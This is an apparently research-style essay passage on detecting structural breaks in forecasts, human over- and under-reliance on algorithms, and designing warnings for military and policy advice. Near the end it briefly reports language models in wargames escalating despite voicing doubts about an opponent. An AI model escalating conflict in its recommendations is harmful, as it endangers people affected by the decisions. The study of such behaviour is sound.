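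The leading models of mid-2025 struggled on most of the datasets, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning made answers more accurate but made models worse at declining to answer. On the questions about events after their training cutoff, models that gave more correct answers tended to be worse at recognising what they could not know. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones would have to be tested to see whether these problems remain.

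An overall score on this benchmark is a poor measure of how a model handles outdated knowledge. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a version with 8,220 prompts. Thirteen groups of questions omitted a necessary fact, and only one group had questions whose answers had changed since training.

The high share of unanswerable questions also makes a detector look more reliable than it would be where breaks are rare. In that version, 44.7% of the prompts had no answer. If a model declined 90% of the unanswerable questions and 5% of the others, about 94% of its refusals would be justified. With the same rates and a break in one week out of 200, that share would fall to the 8% calculated above.

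*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had an internal representation of whether a problem was solvable but often failed to decline the unsolvable ones. A detector that reads a model's internal activity might therefore catch unsolvable problems that the model answers anyway. It could still miss a structural break, because a question about a changed situation may look answerable. In 1988, precedent gave a clear but wrong answer to the question "What will the Soviet Union do after announcing troop cuts?"

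The test proposed in the section on single-decision experiments gives a model a record of past cases and news of a change. It would also measure whether the model recognises a break if some versions replaced the news of a change with news of an equally dramatic event that leaves the old regime intact.

### Forecasting tipping points

Some researchers hope to predict tipping points, which are abrupt and often irreversible changes in a system, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. In October 2026, Caltech announced progress on deep-learning models that predict such changes in *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI*. Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 in *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*.

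The model is trained only on data from before any tipping point, because historical climate records contain none. It forecasts one step ahead, takes its own forecast as the next input, and continues far into the future. A program then checks each forecast against a law of physics. Because the model is trained only on the old regime, it will make bad forecasts beyond the tipping point, and some of them will violate the law, for instance by creating mass from nothing. When a violation exceeds a set limit, the program predicts a tipping point at the date of that forecast. CUSUM checks forecasts against outcomes, but this program uses the physical law, so it doesn't have to wait for outcomes.

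One test used a simplified model of the low clouds that cool the Earth and can suddenly break up as carbon dioxide rises. With conservation of mass as its only physical law, the method forecast the break-up 2.45 years ahead and got the date right to within about ten days. Another test used simulated air flowing over a wing that tilts more and more steeply. The flow behind the wing first changes its pattern, and later the wing stalls and loses lift. The only physical law in the check was that air does not compress or expand as it flows. Models trained only on data from before the first change still mostly forecast the stall correctly.

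Older methods have struggled with the same task. Many look for signs that a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances, as often happens near a tipping point. According to *Time Irreversibility as an Indicator of Approaching Tipping Points in Earth Subsystems* (2026), these methods are prone to false alarms because changing noise can look like a slower recovery. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues found such signals unreliable in the systems they studied. A different method, in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance*, measures how fast a system's variability grows. It gave few false alarms in simulations but was less accurate about timing.

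Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues can also limit false alarms in advance. They measure how badly the model violates the law in n ordinary forecasts and set the alarm level accordingly, with a safety margin of

ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit itself is wrong. Holding false alarms to 7%, as in the cloud test, with 95% confidence requires a margin no larger than 7 percentage points, and therefore at least 377 ordinary forecasts. A simulation can produce these in an afternoon, but no government has records of 377 comparable crises. And 7% would still be high for rare events. If breaks came in one week out of 200 and the detector caught every one, only about one alarm in 15 would be real.

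Politics differs from these systems in more than its shortage of data. The clouds and the wing were simulations in which a known force pushed the system steadily towards its tipping point. A political break can come from one meeting, as when Mao decided in October 1950 to lure the Americans north. Politics also has no law that every correct forecast must obey. A program could reject a forecast in which an army fires more shells than it has, or two governments hold the same town. But the mistaken forecast that the Chinese troops were few and retreating would have passed such checks, because it described something possible.

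## Studies of people and warnings: how advice should say that precedent may not apply

After a detector raises an alarm, someone must still decide whether to set the forecast aside. The clearest case for doing so is Meehl's 1954 example, in which Professor Glotz, who regularly goes to the cinema on Fridays, has broken his leg.

An observer who knows that Glotz broke his leg is right to override a formula based on Glotz's past attendance. The fracture is easy to verify, it nearly always keeps people at home, and it is too rare for the formula to have been fitted to it. In effect, the observer moves Glotz to the reference class of people who broke a leg this week, whose base rate of attendance is close to zero.

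Most apparent exceptions are weaker than a broken leg. Suppose Glotz misses ten Fridays in every 100, two of them for reasons as plain as that. Someone who always predicts that he will go is wrong ten times, and someone who makes an exception only for the two plain cases is wrong eight times. If the second person also makes an exception on ten Fridays when Glotz merely looks tired, and Glotz goes on nine of them, the errors rise to 16.

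People tend to make this second kind of exception. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a statistical prediction found too many exceptions and made more wrong corrections than right ones. Every case has unusual details, and it is easy to think of a reason why one of them should matter.

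Warning that precedent may not apply amounts to claiming that someone has seen a "broken leg", a fact that the forecast leaves out and that makes it unreliable in this case. If the warning only makes people more sceptical, they will override more forecasts, including good ones. A useful warning has to raise the share of overrides that are right.

### Overriding an algorithm

People who have information that an algorithm lacks tend to use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) showed participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. They tended to average the algorithm's prediction with their own, giving the algorithm's about the same weight every time.

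Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, but the shopkeeper knows of a festival that will double sales to 200. Averaging the two gives 150, which is far too low. The next week the algorithm predicts 100 again and the shopkeeper has only a hunch of 120. Averaging gives 110, when 100 would be the better guess. In the experiment, averaging like this raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

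Showing participants which facts the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, presumably because they could then see what it had left out. In a separate experiment, getting participants to depart from the algorithm only because of facts that they alone knew cut the error by 34%.

People make a similar mistake with unfamiliar cases. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, found that participants adjusted an AI's predictions by similar amounts whether or not a case resembled the training data, although unfamiliar cases needed larger adjustments. Participants who saw both kinds of case were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one kind. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites an even less encouraging result by Chiang and Yin, whose participants relied on a model more in unfamiliar cases, although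 it did worse on them. The participants may have found those cases hard too.

After a structural break, a forecast may miss several times in a row, and people may then overreact. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers made larger adjustments to poor forecasts from AI than to equally poor forecasts from a traditional model. The same run of errors could therefore lead one office to correct its forecasts too much and another too little, depending on whether the software is called AI.

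#### When staff were right to disagree

Experienced staff can do much better than these experiments suggest. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a program that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. The staff decided which calls to investigate. A technical fault sometimes replaced the correct figures from the county's records with zeros, so the program displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

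Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The outcomes supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the program marked some cases for mandatory investigation and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. Staff investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked by mistake.

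De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff could still see the original records, had time to read them, and had learned the job before the program existed. The staff had also heard the call. Like the observer of the broken leg, they knew specific facts that the score lacked. A structural break is harder to handle because no database holds a correct record of the new regime. Staff who have only worked with the program may also do worse.

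### Automation bias in security decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite good evidence that the system is reliable. Many writers on military AI expect automation bias to be more common, but recent experiments have had mixed results.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After each answer, participants usually received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people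 more willing to follow an AI than either none or a lot. Switching was sometimes the right choice, though, since some of the advice was correct.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8% of cases and the comparison group in 18%. These cases made up 3.9% and 9% of all the trials analysed, including those with correct advice.

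Kahn and colleagues also count 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's as rejections of correct advice. These figures probably overstate people's distrust. The number of trials is about right for an analysis that included every easier round with AI advice, so many participants who "rejected" the advice had probably already given the answer it recommended.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training" under the relevant conditions, and in 4.6% when testing was still going on. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. A short statement about the conditions in which a system has been tested can evidently affect trained users. The experiment cannot show that training caused the difference, because the public sample came from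 nine countries and took the test three years earlier.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the Israeli personnel who took part were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

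The gap compares how often people approved strikes, not how often they were right to, so closing it does not mean that decisions improved. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. An experiment also can't easily reproduce weeks of war in which a staff has to process a very large number of targets.

These tasks are narrow. Christopher Whyte's crisis simulations with military and policy professionals are closer to strategic decisions. According to the VCU Wilder School, participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when an AI had authority to decide, but behaved much as usual when it was a tactical aid. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations of decisions about lethal force whose results suggest that people may sometimes ignore a support tool's data entirely.

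People rely too much on software in some settings and too little in others. A blanket instruction to trust it less could therefore make decisions worse, so the warning has to state what is wrong with the particular forecast.

### Whether stated uncertainty helps

The simplest warning is a statement that the system is unsure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI that reported high or low certainty. On a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 when the AI reported high certainty and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it reported low certainty. The difference was statistically clear but small. Explaining why the AI was uncertain changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

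A stronger reaction to a warning is not necessarily a better one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answer, but no more accurate, because they had become suspicious of right and wrong answers alike. Expressing medium uncertainty may even increase trust, according to a finding cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

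Confidence scores are more specific than hedges because they differ from case to case. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, also discussed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. This is a serious problem after a structural break, when the commander's experience may be as out of date as the training data. The commander can then learn from a low score that the forecast is poor, but not what to expect instead.

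A good record can also lead people to disregard a warning. Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its advice more strongly than its stated confidence did. That accuracy may be excellent just before a structural break.

In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so a forecast that is confidently wrong about a new regime could reduce the checking that might expose the error.

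Uncertainty also has to change the probabilities and the recommendation, because a caveat in the explanation is of little use if they stay the same. In Payne's wargames, the models' output included doubts about an opponent's restraint, but the models still escalated.

### Designs for a better warning

An experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues directly supports marking unusual cases. They warned people when a case had features outside the normal range of the training data, which brought people's predictions 35% closer to the best possible ones on average. An "endorsement", used when a case was typical, brought predictions 28% closer, and the two messages together brought them 49% closer. The messages also helped with cases only slightly outside the range.

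Endorsements are risky after a structural break, however, because the inputs may still look ordinary. If a bank is correctly told that a loan application is typical, it might assume that the forecast is sound. An endorsement should therefore state only that the inputs are familiar, and the system should show a warning if recent forecasts have started to miss in the same direction. Most alarms are false when breaks are rare, so the warning should also give the probability that a break has occurred.

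Decision aids should name the reference class and its size, a proposal that follows from Kahneman and Tversky's advice to forecasters. "80% of similar attacks succeeded" could mean eight attacks out of 10 or 80 out of 100. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94% with 10 cases and from 71% to 87% with 100. A commander who needs a 75% chance of success should know how many cases there were, and whether "similar" means the same enemy, the same terrain or only the same decade.

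A system could also list the assumptions its forecast depends on, such as "no third country joins the war". This too is a proposal, but an experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues supports it indirectly: people used an algorithm better once they could see which facts it took into account. An assumption helps most if someone can check it and knows what to do when it fails. Truman's order of September 1950 contained such a condition, but the advance into North Korea went ahead despite China's warning. The list should therefore name a person who must stop or reapprove the plan when an assumption fails.

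The case for showing the nearest precedents is less clear. In 1988, an analyst could have compared Gorbachev's announced troop cuts with Khrushchev's of 1960 and noted that this time inspectors were visiting missile sites. An official would have learned more from that comparison than from a percentage. But people give too much weight to vivid details, and one memorable precedent can lead them to overlook 50 dull ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly notes that access to a language model's sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. A sensible version of this proposal would choose precedents by a fixed rule, include failures as well as successes, and state the most important difference between each precedent and the current case.

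Separate forecasts for the old and the new regime would show how the system reached an overall probability. A 73% chance of success may mean 73% under either regime, or 80% if nothing has changed and 40% if it has. Finding out which regime applies could change the decision only in the second case. Separate forecasts cover only regimes that someone has thought of, so the system should leave some probability for "neither of these" and show that it has no forecast for that case.

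Abstaining means giving no forecast. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a design in which a detector passes any unfamiliar case to a person. *AbstentionBench* tested whether language models decline questions they can't answer. Declining solves only part of the problem, because the person who receives the case may do no better. When an attack is already under way, giving no forecast also tends to favour continuing it. A system that withholds its forecast should still give the reason, list the options and suggest what to find out.

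Finally, every recommendation to press could come with a case for holding and a case for settling. Some evidence suggests this would help language models. In Elbaum and Panter's wargame, asking Mistral-7B to think about de-escalation cut its escalation score by 57%. Applying the idea to human decisions is a proposal. It resembles "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for instance by having them write down their own first. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, cognitive forcing may reduce over-reliance, but it takes more effort. Busy officers could well treat the extra cases as a formality.

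Shereshevsky gives another reason to include the option of holding. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could find only a limited number of targets. Software that finds 50 targets a day removes that limit. The argument is theoretical, but a list that contains only targets clearly leaves out the choice not to strike. Likewise, advice to accept a ceasefire should include the case for holding out for better terms.

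### A sample warning

The press-or-hold example from the theory section shows how these elements fit together. The details of the record and the neighbouring country are invented.

> I recommend holding for one week with the attack ready, and pressing only if no further sign of intervention appears. Pressing succeeded in 40 of 50 earlier operations against this opponent (80%), but a neighbouring country threatened to join the war yesterday, and that had not happened in any of those operations. In the two closest cases, the neighbour moved troops to the border without making a threat, and stayed out. The estimated chance that it will intervene this time is 17%, based on one report and a rough judgment of how often such threats are bluffs. Pressing has an 80% chance of success if the neighbour stays out and 40% if it intervenes, or about 73% overall. At the stakes you gave (a gain of 10 or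 a loss of 30), it needs more than 75%. These figures leave out any change that nobody has yet identified. The case for pressing now is that enemy reserves may arrive in about ten days. Holding keeps the ground already won and leaves time to check the threat. The case for settling is that the opponent is weak and may accept terms that it would refuse once it had an ally. Nobody has estimated what those terms would be worth, so I recommend getting an estimate before the review. I advise against pressing if a second, independent report confirms preparations to intervene. This advice should be reviewed at once if the opening will close within the week, or if the neighbour could hide its preparations, because a quiet week would then mean little.

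The advice comes first because a commander under pressure may not read further. The warning avoids phrases such as "significant uncertainty", which apply equally to almost any military operation.

An experiment could compare this version with a bare forecast of 73%. Half of the scenarios would contain a real break, and the other half would contain an equally dramatic event that changed nothing. A good warning would make officers press their advantage less often in the scenarios with a real break, but not in the others. The researchers should run the same test with a ceasefire offer, where ignoring a break may mean refusing a good deal.

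### When to wait, and how to check a deadline

The sample warning recommends waiting because pressing at once would lose on average, but waiting can be the better choice even when pressing at once would gain. If the chance of a new regime were 10% instead of 17%, pressing at once would be worth 0.4. As before, a further sign would appear within a week in 60% of cases if the regime had changed and in 3% if it had not. There would be a 91% chance that no sign appeared, and pressing would then be worth 1.3. If a sign did appear, the commander would hold, which is worth 0. Waiting would therefore be worth about 1.2 if the opening were sure to last.

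If the opening has a chance s of surviving the week, the plan is worth 1.2 × s, which is more than 0.4 whenever s is above about one in three. Above that threshold, a commander should wait even if the opening will probably close, as long as waiting has no other drawbacks.

The result depends on how good the new information is. If the neighbour can hide its preparations, so that a sign would appear only 5% of the time under the new regime, waiting is worth 0.42. Pressing at once would then be better unless the opening were about 96% certain to last. The requests for more intelligence in Whyte's simulations could be a way to get useful information or only a delay.

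The deadline has as much influence on the answer as the forecast. If a planner says the opening will certainly close this week, s is zero and the commander should press. But if half of such deadlines have proved false, s is about one half, waiting is worth 0.6, and the advice is to wait. A claimed deadline is itself a forecast, so it needs its own reference class and evidence. Van Evera's judgment that real windows are rare is a reason to start with some doubt.

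An adviser should first establish what will physically change on the date in question, and who says so. Reserves already on trains are better evidence than a general's feeling that it is now or never. The adviser should also ask what would still be possible afterwards, since an attack may become harder but not impossible. If the claim comes from someone who already wanted to attack, a second person should check it without seeing the first estimate.

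Advice should compare the time needed for checking with the time available. In October 1941, Japan's army chief of staff refused four or five more days of study, which was less than 1% of the two years that the country's fuel might have lasted. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on decision support. A false deadline may therefore favour the attack and also weaken scrutiny of the forecast behind it.

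Deadlines for peace offers need the same checks, which are often easy to make. A government given a ceasefire offer valid until Friday can ask for two more days. If the other side agrees, the deadline was flexible. If it refuses, the deadline may be real or a bargaining tactic, and the government has to weigh what it could still learn by Friday against the risk that the offer will not return.
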